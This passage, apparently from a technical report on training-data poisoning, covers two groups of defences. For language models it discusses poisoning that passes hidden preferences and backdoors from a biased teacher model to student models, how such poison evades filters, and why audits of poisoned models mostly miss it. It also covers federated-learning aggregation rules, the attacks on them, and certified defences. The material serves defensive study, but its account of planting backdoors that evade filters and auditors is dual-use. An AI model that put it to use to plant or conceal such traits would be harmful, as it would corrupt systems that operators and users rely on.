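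The result is weaker evidence against some of the 11 defences than against others. One removes answers at random and is really a control. The four outlier detectors were unlikely to work because every answer in the main datasets came from the biased teacher, leaving no clean majority for comparison. They also used embeddings from a general-purpose model, whereas the original versions of spectral signatures and activation clustering first train a model on the suspect data. The failures of the informed judge and of paraphrasing are stronger evidence because neither method depends on a clean majority.

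The attack's success also depended on the share of poisoned answers rather than their number. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 answers worked as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000. Adding clean data therefore weakens this attack, whereas it did not weaken the backdoors that needed about 250 documents. The attack also worked better with open-ended requests. After training on 5,000 answers to such requests, Gemma-3 named Catholicism more than half the time, compared with less than 20% of the time when the requests allowed less freedom.

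Transfer between models was uneven. After training on answers from Gemma-3, Qwen3-14B named Reagan 96% of the time and Catholicism only 12%, while Gemma-4-12B named Reagan 6% of the time and Catholicism 38%. GPT-4.1 couldn't produce an effective pro-Stalin dataset, perhaps because it resisted the role. In a test with 30 public figures, training made the largest student's responses much more favorable to Neil Armstrong and Marie Curie but had no effect on its responses about Angela Merkel or Pablo Picasso.

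Nobody has fully explained how the preference survives. The researchers suspect that subtle habits of wording point different models towards the same subject because the models learn similar associations from their pretraining text. They mostly failed to reproduce the effect with steering vectors, even though the resulting text openly praised the target, so Blank and colleagues' explanation of subliminal learning may not apply here.

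A single writer with 2,000 items could poison at most 0.2% of the support assistant's training data this way, far below the shares that worked in these experiments. The vendor is a greater danger because its 600,000 items make up 60% of the training set, and it could secretly use one biased model to write them all.

### Auditing the trained models

Draganov and colleagues also tested whether an operator could notice the change after training, using three kinds of audit on models with a preference for Reagan. Petri, an automated auditor, uses one AI model to question the suspect model and another to judge the conversation. In a *prefill audit*, the auditor writes the start of an answer, such as "My loyalty is to", and the model completes it. In the simplest audit, the auditor asks the model directly what its favourite thing is or whom it is loyal to.

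Petri's scores hardly differed between poisoned and clean models. Direct questions worked best, with a GPT-5 judge flagging a problem in every test of the four poisoned models and in 30% of tests of a clean one. But Reagan appeared in only 40% of the judge's explanations for GPT-4.1, 30% for Gemma-3, and none for the other two. Prefill audits gave mixed results and weren't possible on the GPT models. The clean model was always Gemma-3, so only the poisoned Gemma-3 can be compared with a clean version of the same model.

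The team also planted a backdoor that made models favour Catholicism when a request mentioned Reagan. It poisoned half of the 50,000 training items, and the backdoor survived both paraphrasing and the informed judge. Direct questions now raised suspicion in 80% of tests of Gemma-3, but in 20% or fewer for the other models, compared with 10% for the clean model. These questions never led the judge to identify a backdoor.

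The operator might have found a clue in an ordinary ability test. GPT-4.1 Mini averaged 29% on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, after training on the poisoned answers from Gemma-3, compared with 56% after training on clean answers from the same teacher. When GPT-4.1 wrote the answers, the gap was only about 10 points.

### Changing the training instead

If a filter can't find the bad items, the operator can try to limit what the model learns from them. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) do this in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* by penalising the student model when its predictions depart from the original model's. The penalty is strongest in the first third of training and then falls to zero. In tests on worked solutions to maths problems, the student's probability of naming the animal the teacher model preferred rose by an average of 0.85 percentage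 points with the penalty, compared with 3.3 without it. The average gain in maths accuracy fell only slightly, from 23.0 to 22.2 points, though one model's gain fell by 7 points. Paraphrasing the maths problems often left the preference in place.

In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) look for an unknown trait in the model's parameters. They fine-tune the same base model separately on several datasets from one teacher and compare the changes. A trait should change the parameters similarly each time, whereas the changes from useful skills vary with the task. Their method in effect divides the average change in each direction by its variance. A skill with an average change of 5 and a variance of 4 scores 1.25, while a trait with an average change of 1 and a variance of 0.01 scores 100.

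The researchers can then strengthen the highest-scoring direction until the model starts mentioning the trait, or remove that direction. In their experiments, the method revealed animal preferences without any hint of what to look for, and removing those preferences barely affected the model's performance. The method always returns some direction, so a person still has to check whether it represents a trait. The support assistant's operator could try the method on deliveries covering different subjects, provided the same model wrote them all.

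### What filtering still does well

Filtering still takes fewer resources than any other defence against careless work and crude attacks. It removes gibberish, copied answers and obvious triggers before they use up training compute, so attackers have to use subtler methods.

Flag counts can also identify suspect contributors, even when most individual flags are wrong. With a filter that catches 90% of poison and wrongly flags 1% of clean items, an honest writer with 2,000 items would get about 20 flags, while a writer who poisoned 250 of their 2,000 items would get about 242. Even if the filter caught only 20% of the poison, the second writer would get about 67 flags, still far too many to be chance. The operator needs a provenance record to count flags by writer. It should also read the flagged items before accusing anyone, because an honest writer who specialises in an unusual dialect or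 subject could get a high count too.

Counting flags doesn't help against an attack like Phantom Transfer, because the filters flag poisoned and clean answers at about the same rate. For text written by a model, the operator has to rely more on the provenance record and on limiting the share of training data that comes from any one model.

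## Combining updates from contributors who keep their data

All of these filters need access to the data, which the operator sometimes doesn't have. Hospitals may be legally unable to share patient records, and phone users may not want to upload everything they type. In federated learning, contributors keep their data and send the operator only model updates. The operator can't check labels, remove duplicates or look for odd wording, but it can choose how to combine the updates, and some methods give a few bad contributors far less influence than other methods do.

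*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) lists Google's Gboard keyboard, Apple's Siri and credit-risk prediction at the Chinese bank WeBank among the uses of federated learning.

### One round of federated averaging

*Federated averaging* is the standard method, and each round has four steps.

1. The server picks some contributors and sends them the current model.
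2. Each contributor trains its copy on its own data, usually for several passes.
3. Each contributor subtracts the model it received from the model it now has, and sends back the difference.
4. The server averages these differences and adds the result to the current model.

If Δᵢ is the update from contributor *i*, then

new model = old model + *w*₁Δ₁ + *w*₂Δ₂ + … + *w*ₙΔₙ,

where *w*ᵢ is contributor *i*'s share of the round's training data. The operator usually has to take each contributor's word for how much data it has. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EnCAgg*, give every accepted update equal weight because a hostile contributor could exaggerate.

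A single Byzantine contributor can make the average of all updates any value it chooses. Suppose eight honest updates to one parameter add up to 8, and a ninth contributor wants the average to be −5. It sends −53, because (8 − 53)/9 = −5. If it only wants to ruin the model, it doesn't need to know what the others sent, because any enormous number will work. Adding honest contributors doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can send a larger number.

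### Rules that resist extreme values

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits how far a minority of extreme values can shift the result. The *coordinate-wise median* takes the middle value of each parameter separately. The *trimmed mean* discards a fixed number of the highest and lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest.

*Krum* compares whole updates. If up to *f* of the *n* contributors may be hostile, it adds up the squared distances from each update to its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours and keeps only the update with the smallest total.

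Suppose ten contributors each send an update for a single parameter. Eight are honest and send 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.1. The other two are hostile and send 10 each.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 28 / 10 | 2.8 |
| Median | The fifth and sixth values are both 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean, two from each end | (4 × 1.0 + 2 × 1.1) / 6 | 1.03 |
| Krum, with *f* = 2 | The total is 0.03 for a 1.0, 0.08 for a 0.9 or 1.1, and about 401 for a 10 | 1.0 |

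If the hostile contributors sent a million instead of 10, only the average would change. But if six of the ten were hostile, they would control the median too.

*Norm-bounding* is a simpler rule that shrinks any update longer than a set limit and then takes the ordinary average. With a limit of 1.5, each 10 in the example becomes 1.5 and the average is 1.1. This is less accurate than the median but needs little more computation than averaging. Krum compares every pair of updates. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that a production round can have up to 5,000 contributors, which makes about 12.5 million pairs.

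Some robust rules can do harm even when nobody is attacking. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives the example of an odd number of honest updates, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. Their average is close to 0, but the median and Krum always return +1 or −1. In a more realistic test, half the training images showed one handwritten digit, a quarter showed another, and so on. Models trained with these rules learned the two most common digits and ignored the other eight.

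### Attacks within the honest spread

Hostile contributors can do better by sending values that look ordinary. Suppose the two in the example send 0.9 instead of 10. The honest average is 1.0, but the plain average becomes 0.98 and the trimmed mean becomes 0.967. Trimming increases the error because it removes both honest values of 1.1 and leaves two values of 0.9. The median stays at 1.0, but only because four honest contributors happened to send exactly 1.0.

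An error of 0.033 hardly matters in one round, but the attackers can push in the same direction every round. If nothing corrected these errors, they would add up to about 3.3 over 100 rounds, more than three ordinary updates. In practice, honest contributors' training pulls the parameter back as it drifts, so the error levels off when that pull balances the attackers' push.

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that this error need not disappear, however long training lasts. Their proof covers every rule that ignores who sent what in earlier rounds, including the median, the trimmed mean and Krum. It holds even if all honest contributors draw their data from the same distribution. With enough contributors, there are training problems on which the error is at least a constant multiple of

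*δσ*² / *μ*,

where *δ* is the hostile share, *σ*² is the random variation in honest updates, and *μ* measures how strongly honest training pulls the model back.

A well-known attack of this kind, "a little is enough", shifts its updates slightly from the honest average, by an amount that depends on how much honest updates vary. These updates can look more normal than honest ones. *PoCQ* (Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury, 2026) compared updates with the group's typical direction using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. The hostile updates averaged 0.69 and the honest ones 0.23.

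### Tracking history

A steady push is easier to see over many rounds than in one. *Worker momentum* replaces each contributor's latest update *g* with a running average,

*m* = 0.9 × (previous *m*) + 0.1 × *g*.

The running average partly cancels out random variation but preserves a constant push. In the example, honest updates have a standard deviation of about 0.07, so a hostile value 0.1 below the average is only 1.4 standard deviations away. If the variation is independent from round to round, the running average reduces the standard deviation to about 0.016, which puts the hostile contributor about six standard deviations away.

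Karimireddy and colleagues proved that combining momentum with a suitable robust rule overcomes these attacks. They also proposed *centred clipping*, which limits how far any update can be from a reference point, such as the result of the previous round. But *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) showed that attackers can use the published reference point to design updates that get past this defence.

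A contributor's history is also useless if attackers can change identity. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that if different contributors can be hostile in each round, their proof of failure applies to every method, with or without memory. They suggest registering all participants in advance. That is practical for 20 hospitals, but a phone that takes part once a month gives the server very little history.

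### Using a small trusted dataset

*FLTrust* (2020) gives the server a small, clean dataset of its own. In every round, the server trains on this data to produce a reference update *g*₀. It then gives each contributor's update *g*ᵢ the weight

max(0, cos(*g*ᵢ, *g*₀)),

where cos is the cosine similarity, and rescales the update to the length of *g*₀. An update that points the opposite way gets no weight, and a contributor gains nothing by sending a huge one. In tests on six datasets, the method produced models as good as those from ordinary averaging with no attack, even when a large fraction of contributors were hostile.

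Zhang and colleagues later got less favourable results when the hostile updates were subtle. The clean data must also represent the people the model will serve. Abed and colleagues add that a hospital network may be unable to assemble such a dataset because the records can't leave the hospitals.

### When honest contributors differ

Suppose ten hospitals train a model together and one of them treats only children. For one parameter, the children's hospital sends 3.0 and the other nine each send 1.0. The correct average is 1.2 if the children's hospital is honest and 1.0 if it is hostile. The server receives the same ten numbers either way, so any rule that uses only those numbers will be wrong by 0.1 or more in at least one case.

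The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all return 1.0. They give the children's hospital no influence over this parameter, so the finished model may serve children badly even though nobody attacked it. Tracking each contributor's past updates can make this worse, because the hospital differs in the same direction every round, as a persistent attacker would. FLTrust helps only if the server's clean data include records from children.

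Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, calculated how much error such differences make unavoidable. Let *g*ᵢ be the direction in which honest contributor *i*'s data would change the model, and *ḡ* the honest average. They assume that

average of ‖*g*ᵢ − *ḡ*‖² ≤ *G*² + *B*²‖*ḡ*‖².

*G* measures the disagreement that remains when the model is the best possible compromise, where *ḡ* is zero. *B* measures how much the disagreement can grow when the model is further from that compromise. If *f* of the *n* contributors are hostile, no method can guarantee any limit on the error unless

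*f*/*n* < 1/(2 + *B*²).

Even below that share, the error *ε* that a method can guarantee is at least

*ε* ≥ (1/8*μ*) × *f* / (*n* − (2 + *B*²)*f*) × *G*².

Here *ε* is the gap between the model's average loss on honest contributors' data and the lowest possible loss. The unavoidable error grows with the number of hostile contributors and with the square of *G*, the disagreement among honest contributors. For 20 hospitals, four of them hostile, the formula gives the following.

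| *B*² | Hostile share must be below | Factor multiplying *G*²/8*μ* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.33 |
| 1 | 33% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 25% | 1 |
| 3 | 20% | No limit |

The proof, which resembles the hospital example, constructs two cases where different contributors are hostile but the messages are identical, and shows that no model can do well in both. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) uses the same kind of argument. The bound describes the worst case, so a real group of hospitals may do much better. But Allouah and colleagues also found a method whose guaranteed error matches the bound up to a constant factor, so the bound can't be tightened by more than that factor.

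Collecting more records from each hospital wouldn't remove this limit, because the children's hospital differs from the others for a real reason, not by chance. As with the screen-reader users, the operator needs outside evidence, such as an audit of the hospital's patient mix. It could also train a separate model for children's hospitals, so that each contributor is compared with similar ones, or let each hospital fine-tune the shared model on its own patients' records. Shejwalkar and colleagues warn, however, that fine-tuning can't repair a badly corrupted model.

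### How hard it is to poison a production system

Most of these attacks come from simulations with many hostile contributors. Shejwalkar and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Google argued that such conditions are unrealistic. Earlier attack papers assumed that up to 25% of contributors were compromised. For an app like Gboard, with about a billion installations, 25% would be 250 million phones.

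They consider 0.1% of devices a realistic upper limit for attackers who can only alter the data on a device, and 0.01% for those who can rewrite its updates. If a billion phones take part, 0.01% is 100,000 phones. At the paper's estimate of about $25 per phone, buying them would cost $2.5 million before the attacker paid any engineers. Someone with that much control over 100,000 phones could make money more directly, for example by stealing passwords.

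The experiments had 1,000 to 34,000 simulated contributors, with 25 to 50 taking part in each round. All attacks were untargeted. The table shows results for plain averaging on two datasets.

| Dataset | No attack | Altered data on 0.1% of devices | Rewritten updates from 0.01% of devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records (Purchase) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

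A loss of nine points is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of plain averaging as highly robust. It is also unclear how much rewritten updates hurt results on a third dataset, of handwriting, because the introduction gives a loss of ten points and the detailed results give about two.

The evidence for simple defences is stronger. With norm-bounding, accuracy usually fell by less than one point even when 1% of devices were compromised. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds, where 0.1% of devices sent rewritten updates, accuracy fell by less than five points. Limiting how much data each device could contribute also worked well against altered data.

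Sampling partly explains how well plain averaging did. If 0.01% of devices are compromised and the server picks 50 per round, only about one round in 200 includes a compromised device. With 5,000 devices per round, about 39% of rounds would include one. A single device can ruin a round if update size isn't limited, so norm-bounding matters more at that scale, where it would limit each device to roughly 1/5,000 of the average.

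The argument also depends on keeping out Sybil accounts, which Shejwalkar and colleagues assume the operator does. If contributing required only an account verified by text message, at the US price of $0.26 each, 100,000 accounts would cost about $26,000. An operator that relies on this argument should therefore check that each update comes from a real device.

Newer attacks challenge other parts of the case. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) argues that earlier attacks looked weak partly because their effects cancelled out from round to round. Its attack pushes in a consistent direction and can use fake contributors as well as compromised ones. In *PCDM*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to create poisoned data that looks legitimate, without interfering with training on the device. They report that the attack largely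 evaded the eleven defences they tested.

Shejwalkar and colleagues did not test backdoors, but *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested them under more realistic conditions than most earlier work. The study simulated 100 contributors with differing data and unreliable connections, of whom 1% to 10% were hostile. The server used no defence and picked ten contributors at random each round, so attackers could not rely on being chosen. A particular contributor has a one in 100,000 chance of taking part in five given rounds in a row.

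Backdoors were much less reliable in these conditions than in idealised tests. On one set of hospital records, one attack worked consistently and three others mostly failed. On a shopping dataset, another attack succeeded at one level of poisoning, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at that level, which an operator would probably notice. But several backdoors still worked well on photographs, film reviews and news articles.

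Together, these studies suggest that it is hard to lower the accuracy of a large phone-based system if the operator limits update sizes and excludes fake devices. They are less reassuring about backdoors, which an attacker can plant without lowering accuracy.

### Small groups of contributors

The risk is different when 20 organisations train a model together, because each is 5% of the contributors. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider deliberate tampering with updates unlikely in such groups, since the members have contracts and professionally maintained systems. Their argument about likelihood is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how much damage a hacked or dishonest member could do.

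Abed and colleagues simulated 20 hospitals, four of them hostile, that classify images of colon tissue without a central server. In their system, PoCQ, four to six other hospitals check each update by comparing its size in each layer of the model, and its overall direction, with the median of the other updates they hold. The table shows accuracy when the hospitals had different mixes of images.

| Rule | No attack | Reversed updates | "A little is enough" |
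|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 77.6% | 67.9% | 77.0% |
| Median | 76.2% | 68.2% | 75.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 76.9% | 67.7% | 76.2% |
| Krum | 45.5% | 42.5% | 55.3% |
| PoCQ | 77.6% | 77.2% | 76.7% |

PoCQ rejected 91% of the reversed updates but none of the "a little is enough" updates, which did little damage here even to a plain average. Krum did badly even without an attack because it keeps only one hospital's update per round, and no hospital had a representative set of images. When all the hospitals had similar data, Krum's average accuracy across the tests rose from 46% to 67%.

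PoCQ and two competing systems were tested against five attacks, each involving four hostile and 16 honest hospitals. Across the five attacks, PoCQ excluded a hostile hospital in eight of 20 cases and an honest one in four of 80. The competing systems each excluded a hostile hospital in 12 of 20 cases, but one also excluded an honest hospital in 25 of 80 cases and the other in 42. PoCQ excludes hospitals temporarily for unusual updates and permanently for provable cheating, such as copying another hospital's update exactly.

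Excluding hospitals can increase the share of attackers among those that remain. In one test, six hospitals voted dishonestly against others' updates and four sent poisoned updates. PoCQ removed the six dishonest voters but also suspended four honest hospitals, so the poisoners made up four of the ten that remained, and accuracy fell to 67.7%. When eight hostile hospitals sent reversed updates, PoCQ reached 77.6% accuracy. With ten, it rejected 96% of honest updates and reached only 13.2%.

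The EnCAgg method from Zhang and colleagues can tolerate a hostile majority because at least two contributors are known to be honest. It reduces each update to two numbers that capture as much of the variation as possible, then groups updates that lie close together. The distance between two of the known honest updates determines what counts as close. The server keeps the group that best matches the known honest contributors, tries to recover honest updates just outside it, and averages the result.

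The researchers tested EnCAgg with 20 contributors on CIFAR-10 photographs. The attack was again "a little is enough". Hostile contributors could switch between honest and poisoned updates, so the percentages below are upper limits for any round.

| Rule | No attack | Up to 10% hostile | Up to 60% hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 82.0% | 37.1% | 16.8% |
| Median | 62.1% | 31.9% | 16.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 81.2% | 36.2% | 16.7% |
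| Krum | 73.5% | 73.3% | 17.2% |
| FLTrust | 80.6% | 56.5% | 20.2% |
| EnCAgg | 81.6% | 81.0% | 80.7% |

The theoretical limit assumes that the server doesn't know which contributors are honest, so EnCAgg's success against a hostile majority doesn't contradict it. Relying on known honest contributors does make them attractive targets, because an attacker who took over the two reference hospitals could influence what EnCAgg accepts. In a separate test, the researchers designed an attack with full knowledge of the method. With 60% of contributors hostile, EnCAgg still reached 94.7% accuracy, compared with 70% to 76% for the other rules.

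The same type of attack lowered a plain average's score by less than one point in the hospital test and by 45 points in the photograph test, even though the hostile share was smaller in the photograph test. The number of updates may explain much of the difference. The hospitals combined their models 50 times, each time after five passes through their data. The contributors in the photograph test sent an update after every small batch, about 5,000 times, which gave small errors more chances to add up. The datasets and models also differed, so this explanation isn't certain. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work that found federated averaging less vulnerable than combining updates after every batch.

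### When the server can't see individual updates

A server can sometimes reconstruct parts of a contributor's data from an update, even if the data never leaves the device. *Secure aggregation* addresses this by letting the server learn only the sum of all the updates. In a simple version, each pair of contributors agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts, so the numbers cancel in the sum.

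Suppose A, B and C want to send 0.9, 1.0 and 10. A and B share the secret 40, A and C share 7, and B and C share 25.

| Contributor | Update | Calculation | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 + 40 + 7 | 47.9 |
| B | 1.0 | 1.0 − 40 + 25 | −14 |
| C | 10 | 10 − 7 − 25 | −22 |
| Total | 11.9 | The secrets cancel | 11.9 |

The server gets the correct total but can't detect that C sent an extreme value, so it can't calculate a median, a trimmed mean, Krum's distances or FLTrust's weights, and it can't track any contributor's history. Contributors could shorten their own updates before sending them, as norm-bounding requires, but a hostile one would skip this step.

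A *cryptographic range proof* lets the server check that a hidden number lies within agreed limits. The contributor first publishes a *commitment*, which hides the number but prevents the contributor from changing it later. In one method, the contributor then writes the number in binary and commits to each digit separately. The contributor proves, without revealing the digits, that each is 0 or 1 and that together they make up the committed number.

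If updates are in hundredths and the limit is eight binary digits, the largest value is 255 hundredths, or 2.55. An update of 10 would be 1,000 hundredths, which takes ten binary digits, so no valid proof exists. (Negative updates need a fixed amount added first.) The contributor must also prove that the masked number it sends contains the number it committed to. Otherwise it could commit to 1.0 and send 10.

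With this limit, the two hostile contributors in the earlier example of ten could send at most 2.55 each, and the average would be 1.31 instead of 2.8. Range proofs don't stop attacks that stay within the honest spread, since any reasonable limit would allow those values. The proofs also take extra computing and bandwidth. Even the small network in the hospital test has about 1.66 million parameters, and proving a separate range for each could be too much for a phone.

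Another compromise is to apply secure aggregation to small groups. An operator could divide 100 contributors at random into ten groups of ten, learn only each group's average, and take the median of the ten averages. Two hostile contributors could then corrupt at most two averages, but ten could corrupt most or all of them. Smaller groups also reveal more about their members through each average.

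Many operators don't face this conflict yet because their software supports neither protection. Of the nine industrial platforms that Chen and colleagues list, four offer secure aggregation, two offer a robust rule such as Krum, and only IBM's offers both.

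## Guarantees that hold whatever a few contributors submit

Researchers usually test filters and aggregation rules against known attacks, and a new attack may get past these defenses. A *certificate* is a proof that a prediction stays the same no matter what a stated number of contributions contain, so it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) describes the general aim as proving that the worst effect of any poisoning strategy stays below a known limit.

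A certificate doesn't show that the answer is right. If all the vendor's writers misread the returns policy, the support assistant may give a wrong answer that no set of 59 bad items could change. The operator also has to justify the choice of 59, because the certificate gives little protection if one writer can easily submit 250 bad items.

### The limit for malicious errors

Some guarantees are impossible. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied an adversary who can replace a random share of the training items with anything at all. They proved that no training method can guarantee an error rate below *e* once that share reaches

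*e* / (1 + *e*).

For an error rate of 5%, the limit is about 4.8%.

*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives a simpler version of the proof, which the support assistant can illustrate. Suppose 5% of customers ask whether gift cards are refundable, so a model that gets this wrong has an error rate of at least 5%. Of the 1,000,000 training items, 47,619 are malicious and give the wrong answer about gift cards. The other 952,381 are honest, and 5% of them, also 47,619, give the right answer to that question. The training data would look the same if the true policy were the opposite, so more data or computing power can't help.

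Random mistakes do far less harm than targeted ones. If 4.8% of all labels were wrong at random, about 95% of the gift-card answers would still be right, and a model could learn from the majority. With enough data, a learner can in principle tolerate any rate of random label errors below 50%.

The limit describes the worst case, so a particular product may do better. Kearns and Li also showed that learning is possible when the malicious share is below *e*/4, or 1.25% in this example, although finding a good enough model may take an impractical amount of computing. Unlike their adversary, a poisoner can often choose which honest items to replace. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that in several models of adversarial noise, the malicious share is essentially the lowest error rate any method can achieve.

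A contributor who supplies 2,000 of the million items controls 0.2% of them, and by this reasoning could force an error rate of about 0.2%. Even that low average could mean a wrong answer to every question about one product, and a backdoor may not affect the average at all. An operator worried about such attacks needs guarantees for individual answers.

### Partition and vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtain such guarantees by training many models on separate data.

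1. Apply a fixed hash function to each item, and use the result to assign the item to one of *k* parts.
2. Train a separate model on each part, with a fixed order of items and a fixed random seed.
3. Give every model the same input, and return the answer with the most votes.

Adding or removing one item changes only one part, and therefore at most one vote. If the winning answer has *n*₁ votes and the runner-up *n*₂, the answer is safe against

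(*n*₁ − *n*₂ − *t*) / 2

changes, rounded down, where *t* is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 if it would go to the winner.

Suppose 250 models vote 180 to 60, with the other 10 votes scattered. In the worst case, each poisoned item moves one vote from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the gap of 120 by two. After 59 poisoned items the winner still leads 121 to 119, and a sixtieth would produce a tie. Altering an existing item counts as two changes, because the old and new versions may fall in different parts.

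Ghitu and Wicker (2026) point out in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* that the operator doesn't need to start with clean data. If 59 of the items are already poisoned, the same calculation shows that removing them would not change the answer.

The proof fails if information passes between the parts. Levine and Feizi had to correct borrowed software that adjusted every image using statistics calculated from the whole dataset. A filter trained on all the data would cause the same problem, because one contributor's items could cause it to remove another contributor's items from a different part.

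### Counting contributors instead of items

A limit of 59 items offers little protection against the vendor's writers. If one of them submitted 250 poisoned items, the number that planted a backdoor in the pretraining experiment, hashing each item would spread them over about 158 of the 250 parts. Each model would train on only one of them on average, which is probably too few to affect it, but the certificate wouldn't cover an attack of that size.

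The hash can instead use the contributor's identity, so that everything from one contributor goes into the same part. No group of 59 contributors can then overturn a vote of 180 to 60, however much each one sends.

This works best when there are many contributors of similar size. With only 300 writers, about 75 of the 250 parts would contain no vendor data. The operator could instead use 50 parts, with an average of six writers each. A vote of 30 to 18 would then be safe against any five writers, and a lead of three votes would protect against one. A vendor that directed all its writers to submit poisoned data could still change the result. Putting all the vendor's data in one part would prevent this, but the other 49 models would then learn nothing from 60% of the data.

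Sybil accounts defeat the scheme because the hash treats each account as a separate contributor. The person with 1,000 user accounts would reach about 245 of the 250 parts. Sixty accounts, one more than the certificate covers, would cost only about $16 to verify by text message at US prices. A guarantee that counts accounts therefore depends on how well the operator checks who owns them.

### The cost in accuracy

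Splitting the training data into more parts lets the guarantee cover more changes, up to about half the number of parts, but leaves each model with less data. Levine and Feizi measured this trade-off on three standard image collections. "Certified changes" in the table is the largest number of added or removed items at which at least half the test images were still both classified correctly and certified.

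| Test | Parts | Certified changes | Accuracy of the vote | Average accuracy of one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST, 60,000 items) | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% | 77.0% |
| | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% | 49.5% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10, 50,000 items) | 50 | 9 | 70.2% | 56.4% |
| | 250 | 5 | 55.7% | 35.2% |
| | 1,000 | None | 44.5% | 23.2% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB, 39,209 items) | 50 | 20 | 89.2% | 73.9% |
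| | 100 | 4 | 55.9% | 35.6% |

Digits are easy enough to classify that 3,000 models, each trained on about 20 images and right half the time, can together be right 93% of the time. Photographs are harder, and splitting them into 250 parts instead of 50 made the vote less accurate and reduced the certificate. This is because weaker models disagree more, which shrinks the winner's lead. Nine changes among 50,000 photographs are only 0.018% of the data.

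Guarantees can be even harder to obtain when data items depend on one another. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) studied networks of linked items in which an attacker could alter both labels and links. There was too little data to split into more than about ten parts, and hardly any useful certificates remained against even one poisoned label or link.

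Accuracy falls much less if attackers control only the labels, as paid raters do when the operator chooses the conversations. Every model can then learn from all the inputs, and only the labels have to be divided among the models. With the labels split into 1,000 parts, this version reached 89.0% accuracy on the photographs and could withstand 392 changed labels.

The standard calculation assumes that a single bad item can control a model's vote, which is often too pessimistic. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many changed labels each model can withstand. Suppose ten models vote 8 to 2 and a tie would go to the runner-up. The standard calculation guarantees the answer against two changed labels. But if each of the eight models can withstand 50, an attacker would have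 to change 51 labels in the training data of each of three models, or 153 in total, so the answer is safe against 152.

On the photographs, ten parts analysed in this way withstood up to 26.5% more changed labels at the median test image than 1,000 parts did under the standard calculation. The operator would also train only a hundredth as many models. However, the result covers only changed labels, and the exact calculation is for an idealised network of infinite width.

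### Differential privacy

Partition and vote requires many models, but *differential privacy* can limit a contributor's influence on a single model by making the training partly random. It was originally meant to stop a model from revealing personal data. The operator usually caps how far each item can move the parameters in one update, much as norm-bounding caps updates in federated learning, and then adds random noise.

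Let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ in one contribution. For any set of possible models, the method guarantees that

P(*D* produces a model in the set) ≤ exp(*ε*) × P(*D*′ produces a model in the set) + *δ*,

where exp(*ε*) is 2.718 to the power *ε*. A smaller *ε* gives a stronger guarantee. The guarantee is called pure if *δ* is zero.

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, extended this to *k* poisoned items by applying the inequality *k* times. If a bad behaviour would occur at rate *r* with honest data, averaged over the randomness in training, then under a pure guarantee poisoning can raise it to at most

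exp(*kε*) × *r*.

Suppose the support assistant would reveal another customer's address in 0.1% of tests even with honest data, and the operator has a pure guarantee with *ε* = 0.5 per contributor.

| Malicious contributors | Highest possible rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.16% |
| 4 | 0.74% |
| 10 | 14.8% |
| 13 | 66.5% |
| 14 or more | No limit below 100% |

For 20 contributors the formula gives an upper limit of about 2,200%. A rate can't exceed 100%, so this limit guarantees nothing, though the true rate could still be low. When Ma and colleagues attacked simple models trained this way, their attacks worked once they could poison enough items, but did less damage than the theory allows. They couldn't tell whether the protection was stronger than had been proved or whether a better attack would reach the theoretical limit.

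The guarantee also has to apply per contributor rather than per item. With *ε* = 0.5 per item, the bound for a writer with 2,000 items would have an exponent of 1,000, making it useless. The operator would therefore have to cap each contributor's total influence. Sybil accounts are again a problem, since 14 are enough to exhaust the guarantee in the table.

Google used differential privacy throughout the pretraining of *VaultGemma* (2025), a language model with 1 billion parameters. The guarantee is *ε* ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, with a tiny *δ*. Google's aim was privacy, but the formula also gives a rough idea of the protection against poisoning. Ignoring *δ*, one bad sequence could raise the probability of a behaviour from 0.1% to as much as 0.74%, two could raise it to 5.5% and three to 40%. For four or more, the bound is above 100%, so it sets no limit. Some documents appeared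 up to seven times in the training data, and each repeated sequence counts separately, so even one poisoned document could exceed what the guarantee covers.

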